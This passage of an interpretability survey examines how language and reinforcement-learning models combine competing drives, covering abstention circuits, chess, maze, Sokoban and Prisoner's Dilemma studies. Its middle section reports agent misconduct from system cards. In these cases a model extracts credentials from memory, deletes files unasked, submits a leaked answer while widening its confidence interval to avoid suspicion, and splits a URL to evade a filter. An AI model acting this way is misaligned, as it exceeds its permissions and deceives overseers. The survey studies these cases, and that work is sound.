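Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice the length of the activation they were changing. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the same features affect abstention at the values they normally take. They first reproduced the original effect in Gemma 2 2B, where steering raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. Then they changed the "unknown" feature only at the last token of the name. Abstention changed by 1.5 percentage points when they set the feature near the top of its natural range, with a confidence interval that included zero, and rose by 12 points when they set it to the extreme value that the original steering reached.

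Gemma's accuracy on questions about the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and similar items was 11.2 points higher when the question used a common name instead of a rare one like "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common name into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the value of the "known" feature recovered none. The activation therefore contained useful information that this feature did not carry.

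Che and Li also tested broader directions, computed from the difference between average activations on known and unknown entities. They swapped values along these directions between matched questions and measured how much of the natural difference in abstention each swap accounted for.

| Model | "Unknown" value copied into a known-entity question | "Known" value copied into an unknown-entity question |
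|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adds 89% of the difference | Removes 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Adds 27% | Removes 61% |

In Gemma, a familiarity signal at one token removes much of the abstention, as the Haiku account would predict. In Llama, an unfamiliarity signal is nearly enough to cause abstention, but a familiarity signal barely reduces it. This pattern would arise if several parallel mechanisms could each keep the model from answering. Che and Li suggest that later components may instead compensate for the edit.

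Other researchers have also found that detecting an unknown entity is easier than controlling the response to it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2 2B's activations to separate questions about real and fake entities perfectly, but adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model fabricate more. Their fake entities had obviously invented names, such as "Norlandia". The length of a name's initial vector alone correctly sorted 83% of cases before any layer had run, so the detector may partly respond to how a name looks.

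Galeone and colleagues also report a cosine of only 0.12 between a detection direction and a refusal direction. This figure is hard to interpret because they built both directions from short lists of opening words that contrast "I" with "The". Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction produced refusals on 73% of one set of fake questions and 60% of another, and false refusals on 1.8% of real questions.

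Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a similar recognition feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, but steering with it did not make refusals better match what the model knew. Ablating 200 features raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and lowered correct ones from 8% to zero. An intervention can therefore make a model invent more answers by damaging its recall, without removing any block on answering.

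These results don't rule out the Haiku circuit, because it involves groups of features in a different model. But the Haiku interventions were unusually strong, and nobody has repeated them at the values those features normally take.

### Models that answer by default

Abstention may not be the default in every chat model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model never declined an obscure question about facts from before its knowledge cutoff, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. Qwen often abstained in response to a recent date, but not in response to unfamiliar facts alone.

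The study also found no feature that marked made-up answers, and concluded that Qwen attempts an answer by default. Steering against refusal turned 77% of a sample of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of a separate sample of correct answers stayed correct. This indicates that Qwen had mostly refused questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the later-event questions that it failed to answer correctly. The study groups it with Haiku and Gemma as a model that abstains by default, and attributes the difference from other models to post-training. But a high refusal rate could also come from a mechanism that is off by default but easily triggered. Showing that a model abstains by default requires evidence that the block on answering is active before the question gives a reason for it. The Haiku graph suggests that this is true of Haiku.

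### Lifting a block and outbidding it

Haiku's resting state resembles that of Wentworth's committee, which does nothing until all its members agree. In Haiku, however, a strong enough familiarity signal can remove the block by itself. A simplified version of the circuit is

c = max(0, d + u − k),

where c is the activity of the "can't answer" features, d is their default input, u is the input from an unfamiliar name and k is the inhibition from a familiar one. Suppose d is 2. For Batkin, u might be 2 and k might be 0, so c is 4 and the model declines. For Karpathy, u might be 0 and k might be 3, so c is 0 and the model answers, even though it knows no suitable paper. If k is 5 for Jordan, raising u from 0 to 2 still leaves c at 0, which would explain why activating the "unknown name" features did not cause a refusal.

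*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in an unrelated task. Researchers insert a concept, such as bread, into a model's activations and test whether the model reports detecting it. Gate features maintain a default answer of "No" until features carrying evidence of the concept suppress them. Ablating the evidence features makes the main gate more active. The gates remain after researchers remove the model's ability to refuse, so this kind of default need not be part of a safety mechanism. However, the correlation between the main gate's activity and the detection rate was only −0.228, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

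Haiku's abstention circuit partly passes the test for separate parts. Researchers can remove the block by changing the familiarity features, and the features that favour naming a sport then produce an answer. The parts are less clearly separate in Gemma, where the "unknown" feature also disrupts recall. Haiku's circuit passes the survival test in a limited sense. The features that favour naming a sport stay active while Haiku apologises, but they support only a guess, because Haiku has no correct answer about Batkin.

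No one has tested whether the model would name a sport if the features favouring that answer were strengthened while the "can't answer" features stayed at their normal level. Strengthening the "known answer" features doesn't test this, because it weakens the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues describe the sports path as "outvoted", which suggests that strengthening it enough could change the outcome.

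On present evidence, the circuit fails the evaluation test. Its features track whether the model recognises something, and no one has shown that they score the consequences of answering. They might still amount to an estimate of whether an answer would be correct, which is one such consequence, but the Karpathy example counts against this. Karpathy's name helped to lift the block on a question about a specific paper, although the model had only a general idea of Karpathy's field. An evaluator of the answer would have had to distinguish knowledge of the field from knowledge of the paper.

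## Rule-breaking by an agent: features that first promote an action and then block it

A language model working as an agent runs commands, edits files and uses the results to choose its next step, so a bad decision can do damage that a wrong answer would not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a study of early versions of the model that broke rules or caused damage to finish a task. Some features linked to these actions could either encourage or stop them, depending on how strongly the researchers amplified the feature.

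### A search for missing credentials

In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" Mythos Preview then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and finally tried to extract tokens from the memory of a supervising program.

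A sparse-autoencoder feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected a running program and grew stronger during the memory scan. Another, for "unsafe and risky code", peaked when the model suggested low-level tools for reading the memory. Anthropic found signs that the model represented these actions as unsafe, but no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

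Features that favoured continuing were also active. One responds to persisting after failure, another to fallback methods, and a third, which responds to words like "jackpot", grew stronger with partial success. The researchers speculate that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk. That would be additive combination, but a veto with a high threshold would have produced the same observations.

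### Amplifying the risk feature

Anthropic tested the effect of the "unsafe and risky code" feature by steering with it while the model continued this session many times. The researchers added the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token, at strengths set as fractions of the stream's average norm. They used a judging model to measure how often the model kept searching for credentials.

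Steering in either direction reduced the search. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model never considered inspecting the running program and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they added a moderate amount of the feature, the model often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. These refusals appeared at steering strengths well below those that made the output incoherent, so general damage to the model probably does not explain them.

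In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more frequent, and only stronger amplification stopped it. The researchers describe this rise and fall but don't publish the curves or say in how many settings it occurred.

Both patterns could come from one curve with different starting points. The risk feature was already active in the credential session, so the unsteered model may have been near the peak, where either strengthening or weakening the feature lowers the rate. A session in which the feature was weak would start on the rising side, where strengthening it raises the rate. The published curve comes from a single session, and its confidence intervals reflect only variation between continuations of that session.

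### Two rules that produce the same curve

Let s be the amount of amplification, and suppose that the pull towards the action is −2 + 2s, because a more salient idea is easier to act on. If nothing opposes this pull, the probability of acting is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−2 + 2s))).

A veto with a threshold at s = 2.5 would have no effect on this probability below the threshold and would reduce it to zero above it. On a graph, the rate would climb smoothly and then drop vertically.

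A weighted sum can also rise and fall if the objection grows more steeply than the pull. Suppose the objection is s²/2, which makes the total

−2 + 2s − s²/2.

Doubling s doubles the added pull but quadruples the objection, so the objection eventually wins.

| Amplification s | Rate with no objection | Rate with a fixed veto | Rate with a weighted sum | Share a varying veto must block to match the sum |
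|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 38% | 24% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 50% | 43% |
| 3 | 98% | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| 4 | over 99% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | over 99% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The shape of the curve can't show which rule the model uses, even though the fixed veto and the weighted sum look different here. A real veto's threshold might vary between continuations. If it varied enough to block the shares in the final column, the veto would match the sum exactly. An objection much steeper than s²/2 would also make the sum fall almost as abruptly as the fixed veto.

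Changing the pull separately could distinguish a weighted sum from a varying veto. Suppose a researcher held s at 4 and strengthened the feature for persisting after failure enough to add 4 to the pull. Under the weighted sum, the action rate would rise from 12% to 88%. Under the varying veto, it would stay at about 12%, because the veto would block the same 88% of continuations however strong the pull became. Anthropic reports no such experiment, so outbidding remains untested.

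The risk feature also does poorly on the test for separate parts. Steering with it changes both the tendency to take the action and the tendency to block it, so it can't be used to control either one alone.

### A possible guilt circuit

Anthropic believes that these features encode both the content of a forbidden action and a negative connotation. Weak steering mainly makes the idea of the action more salient, while stronger steering engages a "guilt/refusal circuit" that can "compete with and ultimately override the action". The researchers do not decide whether this is a sum, as "compete" suggests, or a veto, as "override" suggests. They present the features' dual role as their interpretation of the results rather than an established mechanism.

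Their supporting evidence comes from emotion vectors, which they obtained from the model's activations on stories about characters feeling particular emotions. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature all represented negative, high-arousal emotions. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. The pattern fits the explanation, but the overlap is small, since an emotion vector at that cosine accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length.

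The researchers did not trace the components of the proposed circuit. Ablating the model's refusal direction while amplifying the risk feature would help show whether the block uses the ordinary refusal path.

The steering also affected every token, including the user's request, so the model may have refused because the whole task looked dangerous, without evaluating the credential search itself. Adding the feature only where the model plans the search would better test whether the model evaluates actions.

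### Emotion, rigour and written reasoning

A second set of experiments concerned destructive actions in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude models work on software. Examples include overwriting another developer's work, deleting files the user had not asked to delete, and altering a live database in response to a diagnostic question. Anthropic used the following method:

1. Find real sessions in which the model took a destructive action without adequate permission.
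2. Cut each transcript just before that action.
3. Let the model continue from the cut many times, with and without steering.
4. Compare how often it deliberates in writing and how often it takes a destructive action.

This design gives every version of the model the same opportunity to break a rule. But it starts late, when earlier steps may already have committed the model to a risky approach, so it could miss a block that normally works sooner.

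The researchers steered the model with a large set of emotion vectors, sparse-autoencoder features and persona vectors. Persona vectors come from comparing the model's activations under prompts that tell it to adopt different personalities. Three groups of these vectors and features had reliable effects.

| Vectors added | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed | Less | More |
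| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Rigour, such as perfectionist, cautious and analytical | More | Fewer |

The same relationships held in unsteered sessions. Just before the model took a destructive action, positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative emotion and rigour vectors were less active, than in similar sessions where it went on to deliberate harmlessly.

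The effect of positive emotions surprised the researchers. They suspect that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it deliberate first, much as people in a bad mood ruminate and feel less able to act. They also found that deliberation generally made destructive actions less likely, apparently because it drew attention to the risks.

Some of the blocking therefore seems to happen through written reasoning. An internal state affects whether the model deliberates, and the model then raises an objection while deliberating. Unlike a proposal before Wentworth's committee, the action can go ahead without the model considering the objection. If a peaceful state prevented the reasoning that raises the objection, it would not have to outweigh the objection.

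The experiments don't establish how much of the effect occurs through the written reasoning, because the emotion vectors might also influence the action directly. Holding the written reasoning fixed while changing the emotion vectors would separate the two effects.

### What post-training changed

Given the same transcripts, the post-trained model had more active rigour vectors than the base model, while its emotion vectors were mostly similar. This is consistent with post-training teaching the model to deliberate before acting, but the behaviour did not improve uniformly.

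Anthropic also cut transcripts just before several kinds of misconduct and had both the base and post-trained models continue them. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the base model, but its rates of deception and destructive actions were modestly lower. The comparison is limited because the transcripts came from post-trained models, so the base model could have been continuing misconduct that the text already hinted at.

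The researchers could not attribute these changes to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, so a feature that makes an action less likely in one version of the model may not do so in another. In some cases, they searched the training data for key phrases from the misconduct and found examples that had reinforced closely related behaviour. At least some rule-breaking may therefore consist of specific habits rather than a change in one general evaluator.

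### Recognition that does not block

As in the credential session, Mythos Preview continued during one training task despite internal signs of danger or wrongdoing. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered doing this. The result was a valid solution to the task, so the feature can be active even when it is doubtful that the model did wrong.

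Another case gives better evidence that such features track misconduct. The model's instructions forbade it to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. It accidentally searched too broadly, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active while it wrote the search, but features for cheating and holding privileged information became strongly active when the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked value anyway and widened its stated confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Anthropic saw such cover-ups only in earlier versions of the model.

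Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one later model, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while aware that they were transgressive. The evidence comes partly from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns activations into short text descriptions.

In one test, the instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter rejected the model's first attempt to fetch a web address. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments to get past the filter. At those fragments, the NLA's description was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Anthropic cautions that NLAs can invent details and don't show that the model is reasoning about the concepts they name. Here the description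 also accurately described the command itself, so it shows that the model represented the trick, but not that it weighed the rule against the task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "awareness of wrongdoing" among the patterns that NLAs revealed. The model did something it represented as wrong or against the rules, sometimes evading an enforcement control, and described it as routine. In another pattern, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the readout suggested that it had already decided to. Written deliberation may offer little protection in such cases, because the objection comes after the choice. These findings come mostly from an early version of the model, and the analysis used readouts without steering, so it can't show what caused the actions. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign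 of significant misalignment.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic had a judging model score internal readouts from Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on a scale of 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect an internal state to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the published results give little or no indication of how this awareness changes behaviour, or by how much. A judge's view that a state shaped a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the state and measures the choice.

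Case selection also makes recognition look less effective than it may be. Suppose a model recognises that a shortcut is forbidden in 1,000 sessions and stops in 990 of them. Reviewers who study only the other ten will see recognition fail every time, although it may have prevented 990 violations. The reviews of Mythos 5 and 5.1 concentrated on transcripts already flagged as concerning, so they can't establish how often recognition fails to stop the model.

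Measuring this would require sessions in which the model behaved well under similar temptation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Comparing the model's activations in those runs with activations at similar points in the other 34 could help show whether stronger recognition went with restraint.

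## Competing drives in a maze agent and in the Prisoner's Dilemma

When Mythos Preview searched for credentials, features that favoured the search and features that marked it as unsafe were active together. Shard theory predicts such competition in any network trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the computations that led to reward. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed the theory in 2022, mainly to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. For example, if a joke makes a friend smile and the smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to the joke grow stronger and return in similar company.

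Turner and Pope describe conflicts between shards as bidding. A shard that formed when a baby drank juice bids for plans that lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that don't. One way to write this is

B(a) = c₁(s)b₁(a) + c₂(s)b₂(a) + … + cₙ(s)bₙ(a),

where bᵢ(a) is the bid of shard i for action a, and cᵢ(s) is how strongly the situation s activates that shard. This is additive combination with weights that depend on context, so a hostile bid is a penalty and not a veto like those in Wentworth's committee. A shard can also fail to oppose an action because nothing in the situation activates it.

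Shard theory requires the circuits for different drives to be fairly separate. The rival view is that a trained network is one big circuit whose parts are so tightly coupled that none corresponds to a drive. On this view, each reward adjusts the whole network and slightly changes the probability of every action. Image-recognition networks give this view some support because their later features depend on a great many earlier ones, but researchers have isolated more independent circuits in transformers. The test for separate parts can help decide between the two views, because in one big circuit, editing one drive should also affect the others.

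### A maze agent with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was somewhere else after training, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

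Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and it was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the fork or the corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict its choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although walls make that distance a poor measure of walking distance. This is consistent with a drive activated by the sight of nearby cheese.

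The network is convolutional, so its activations form channels, which are grids that correspond to positions in the image. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with values from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. The contrast was weaker across all open squares, where action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% if the cheese was in a different place and 0.88% if it was in the same place. Replacing random channels changed them by about 0.6%.

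When Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value, the agent often headed for the corresponding place in the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other circuits that track cheese. The edits were less effective for places far from the route to the top-right corner, which is consistent with the corner still attracting the agent.

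The researchers also computed a cheese vector, the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and a similar vector for the corner. Their effects were one-sided:

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No effect on going to the cheese | Goes to the cheese much less |
| Top-right corner | Goes to the corner more | No effect on going to the corner |

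Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects at once. This supports the view that the drives are separate, although the evidence for the combination comes from example mazes. But subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese rather than weakened a drive to reach it.

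The cheese and the corner each attract the agent, and neither circuit blocks a move towards the other goal, so explaining these results doesn't require a veto.

### Several learned goals on one scale

A more recent study of maze agents tested whether goals learned at different times add up to consistent preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, or first one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and fitted one score to each object:

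P(A reached before B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ converts the difference into a probability. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of pairs that the researchers had held back from the fitting.

After training on the second object, agents still valued features of the first, as shard theory would predict. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have. The old preference thus inhibited a new one during training, not at the moment of choice.

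The fit suggests that several learned preferences ended up on a single scale, as in the utility models other researchers have fitted to language models' choices. But it describes behaviour, not internal mechanisms. The choice was also between two harmless objects, so there was little for a veto to block.

### Pruning bad plans in Sokoban

Blocking a bad plan matters more in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of its rules. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations, to predict whether the agent would push a box off each square and, if so, the direction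 of the next such push. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first planned a route that looked good but could not work, then replaced it with a longer one.

To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, the researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on a short route, and a vector for the right direction at the start of a longer one. The agent then took the longer path in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they edited. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels. Random vectors worked in at most 34%. The "never" vector acts like a block on a square, but these success rates also reflect the push towards the alternative route.

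*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a similar network discards a plan. Some of the network's channels each represent movement in one direction. Learned filters extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles add negative values to these channels, and the same filters carry those values back along the route. This erases the last few steps and lets another route emerge. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations inhibits the other.

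Erasing what 59 of these plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing the same to only 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels does not explain the difference.

The Sokoban network therefore does suppress bad plans because of where they lead. However, the competing plans all serve one goal, and the network rejects a route because it won't work, not because a second consideration counts against it. The negative values also add to the same channels as the positive ones, and the choice between workable routes depends on their strength.

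### Chess moves found and then discarded

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a clearer case of one tendency overriding another in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They used the logit lens, a method for estimating what a network would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. It takes the conversion into logits that normally follows the last layer and applies it to the residual stream hₗ after an earlier layer l:

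pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W is the matrix that produces the logits. Plotting pₗ for every layer shows where an answer gains or loses probability. These early answers are hypothetical, because the network never uses them. The lens can also miss information that an early layer stores in a form the final conversion can't read.

In many chess puzzles, the network ranked the best move first at a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and, using the same selection criteria, 23,601 that the network solved. The network's look-ahead mechanism still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The network represented later moves of the winning line, and cutting the connection that carried this information made the winning move less likely.

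The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%. Leela has a separate output that estimates who will win. When the researchers applied it to the positions resulting from each move, it rated the correct move above the chosen one in 97.0% of cases. The late layers therefore seem to apply a general preference for safe play, even where the network's own estimate of the consequences favors another move.

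Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved without steering. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without steering, so the steering must do more than recover discarded answers. It probably makes play generally more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because sacrifices often win them.

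### A late surge towards cooperation

A similar late reversal occurs in language models that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. Defecting earns more points in any single round whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

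The models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When they had to answer without reasoning, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated every time, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. The researchers then applied the logit lens to prompts that described earlier rounds of mutual defection and compared only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect".

| Model | Late peak for "Cooperate" | Final probability |
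|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.952 | 0.393 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.970 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.970 | 0.589 |

In Llama-3-8B, "Defect" led through the first 24 of 32 layers. "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at the second-to-last layer and fell to 0.393 at the last. The same model without instruction training reached about 0.99 and had no such drop. Instruction training therefore seems to have added the late drop but not the rise before it.

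Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that competence at the game is present but overridden. The early lead for "Defect" is weak evidence of that competence, because the prompts repeat the word in every round of the history. With neutral action names, the final answer followed the repeated action with a probability of 0.85 to 0.93.

They also argue that the final probabilities match how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step. Their results contradict this for Llama-3-70B, which had the highest final probability of cooperating but played almost exactly the Nash equilibrium when it reasoned. The probabilities better match the answers the models gave without reasoning, since the two larger models finished above 0.5 and cooperated.

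### Turning cooperation up and down

To find out whether one direction controls the choice, the researchers clamped it. Clamping replaces the activation's extent along a direction v of length one with a fixed value c:

h → h − ⟨h, v⟩v + cv.

They did this only at the last token and layer 22 of Llama-3-8B, just before the surge. As c rose from −30 to +30 in twenty settings, the probability of cooperating rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent. The rank correlation was therefore 1.000, but this doesn't show that the response was gradual, because a steep switch could produce the same value.

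Steering shows the curve more clearly. The researchers added multiples of the direction at every token in three layers. The log-odds in the table are calculated from the researchers' average probabilities. These log-odds would rise in equal steps if the direction simply added to the gap between the two logits.

| Steering strength | Probability of cooperating | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.005 | −5.3 |
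| 0 | 0.393 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.974 | 3.6 |

The steps are unequal, so later layers do more than pass the added amount along, but cooperation still takes intermediate values. The highest settings are less informative because the text had visibly deteriorated by a strength of 10.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. The researchers repeated the procedure for finding it on three new samples and found three directions that were close to one another but almost perpendicular to the original. Clamping along a new direction barely changed the model's choice. In the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, adding the original direction made the model more likely to hunt a hare alone. The researchers use this result to argue that the direction doesn't merely encode the word "Defect", but the result is equally hard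 to reconcile with a drive to cooperate.

Removing attention heads did much less than steering. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ablated the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past actions. Ablating any one of them changed the probability of cooperating by at most 0.072, and ablating all five together changed it by 0.041. Ablating every head in layer 10 changed it by 0.220, so the method could detect an effect. They conclude that the override is distributed across the network. However, the model has 1,024 heads, and they chose these five for tracking the opponent, not for promoting cooperation.

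### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

The researchers next changed the description of the game while keeping its structure. The table shows how often the first player cooperated without reasoning.

| Description | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, same action names | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
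| Same, with rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models' steady cooperation disappeared only when the action names changed. That change also removed the late surge in Llama-3-8B. The surge was also absent from six randomly generated games with neutral names, where the shape of the curve depended on which name the prompt listed first.

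Describing the game to Llama-3-8B as a neutral task made it cooperate far more often, but barely changed the surge and the final cut in its internal readings. The lens prompts lacked the chat format and used invented histories, which may explain some of this mismatch. Even so, the final cut alone can't explain why the model usually defects.

### Competition without a veto

The last layer of Llama-3-8B, where a veto on cooperation would be most likely, reduced cooperation on most prompts without eliminating it. After that layer, cooperation still had an average probability of 0.393. "Defect" ranked first on every prompt, so the probability of cooperation never exceeded 0.5. Given that limit, an average of 0.393 means the probability could have been zero on at most about a fifth of the prompts.

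Clamping comes close to a direct test of outbidding. A strong enough signal at layer 22 still produced a final cooperation probability of 0.925, so the last layer did not suppress cooperation at every signal strength. The clamp may have outweighed the last layer's correction or prevented it. Measuring how much the last layer shifts the gap between the two logits during clamping would distinguish these explanations. The shift would stay the same if the clamp outweighed the correction and vanish if the clamp prevented it. Either way, the graded response fits additive competition better than a fixed veto.

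The same experiment can't show that separate parts of the network drive cooperation and defection. The probabilities of the two choices always add up to one, so raising one lowers the other whether the network has two drives or a single preference. The maze agent offers better evidence of separate parts, because researchers could change its responses to the cheese and the corner together without the edits cancelling out. The clearest evidence that an overruled computation survives comes from chess, where the look-ahead behind the winning move continues to work after the network stops ranking that move first.

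The results with renamed actions are evidence against a sub-objective for cooperation. Calling an action "Circle" leaves its payoffs unchanged, so a part of the network that scored actions by their consequences should give it the same score. Action names could matter in a repeated game if they hint at how the opponent will play, but the prompts already listed the opponent's earlier moves. The surge looks more like a response to familiar words than an evaluation of what cooperating would achieve.

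## Mixture-of-experts models: routing, writers and opposers

A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into parts, whereas in the earlier cases researchers had to search the networks for directions, heads and channels that might act as separate drives. In most of its layers, several smaller MLPs called experts replace the usual single MLP, and a router saves computation by sending each token to only a few of them. A safety veto could take a simple form in this design, with one expert detecting harm and blocking the answer.

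### Outweighing and displacing

Let x be the vector that enters the expert layer. The router multiplies it by a matrix R to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

p = softmax(Rx).

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ pₑEₑ(x), summed over the top k experts.

The layer then adds the result y to the residual stream. Some models first rescale the chosen weights to sum to one. Mixtral runs 2 of its 8 experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128.

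The formula lets one expert outweigh another. Along a refusal direction v, the layer's contribution is

⟨v, y⟩ = Σ pₑ⟨v, Eₑ(x)⟩.

Suppose two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and write +5 and −9 along this direction. The total is 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, so the second expert's output determines the sign. If the first writes +7 instead, the total is 4.2 − 3.6 = +0.6. The sum therefore gives no expert a veto. An expert's output also can't depend on the others' outputs, because all the chosen experts process the same x in parallel.

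Displacing an expert is closer to blocking it. Suppose the router picks the two highest-scoring experts, and three candidates score 2.0, 1.1 and 1.0. The third contributes nothing. If its score rises by 0.2, it replaces the second, which then contributes nothing. But the router makes this choice, not the rival expert, and the displaced expert never runs, so there is no computation to block. Its score is also a weighted sum of the entries of x, so enough evidence in its favour brings it back. A veto could still arise from the gated neurons inside an expert or from later layers that read the experts' summed output.

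Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured how experts combine in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer's output. Since that output is a sum over experts, each active feature splits exactly into one contribution per expert. At layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Depending on the layer, an average of 1.3 to 2.1 of the eight running experts added nothing to an active feature or pushed against it. However, the method records nothing for inactive features, so it would miss cases in which one expert pushed a feature down far enough to silence it.

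Removing an expert gives a more direct measure of its influence. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a small model had to continue the sentence "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Removing one expert that normally runs on this prompt lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The expert greatly increased the word's probability, but the model could still produce the word without it.

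### Topics, tasks and a standing committee

An expert that acted as a sub-objective would need one recognisable role across many contexts. Studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether experts have such roles, and whether the roles are defined by topic or by function.

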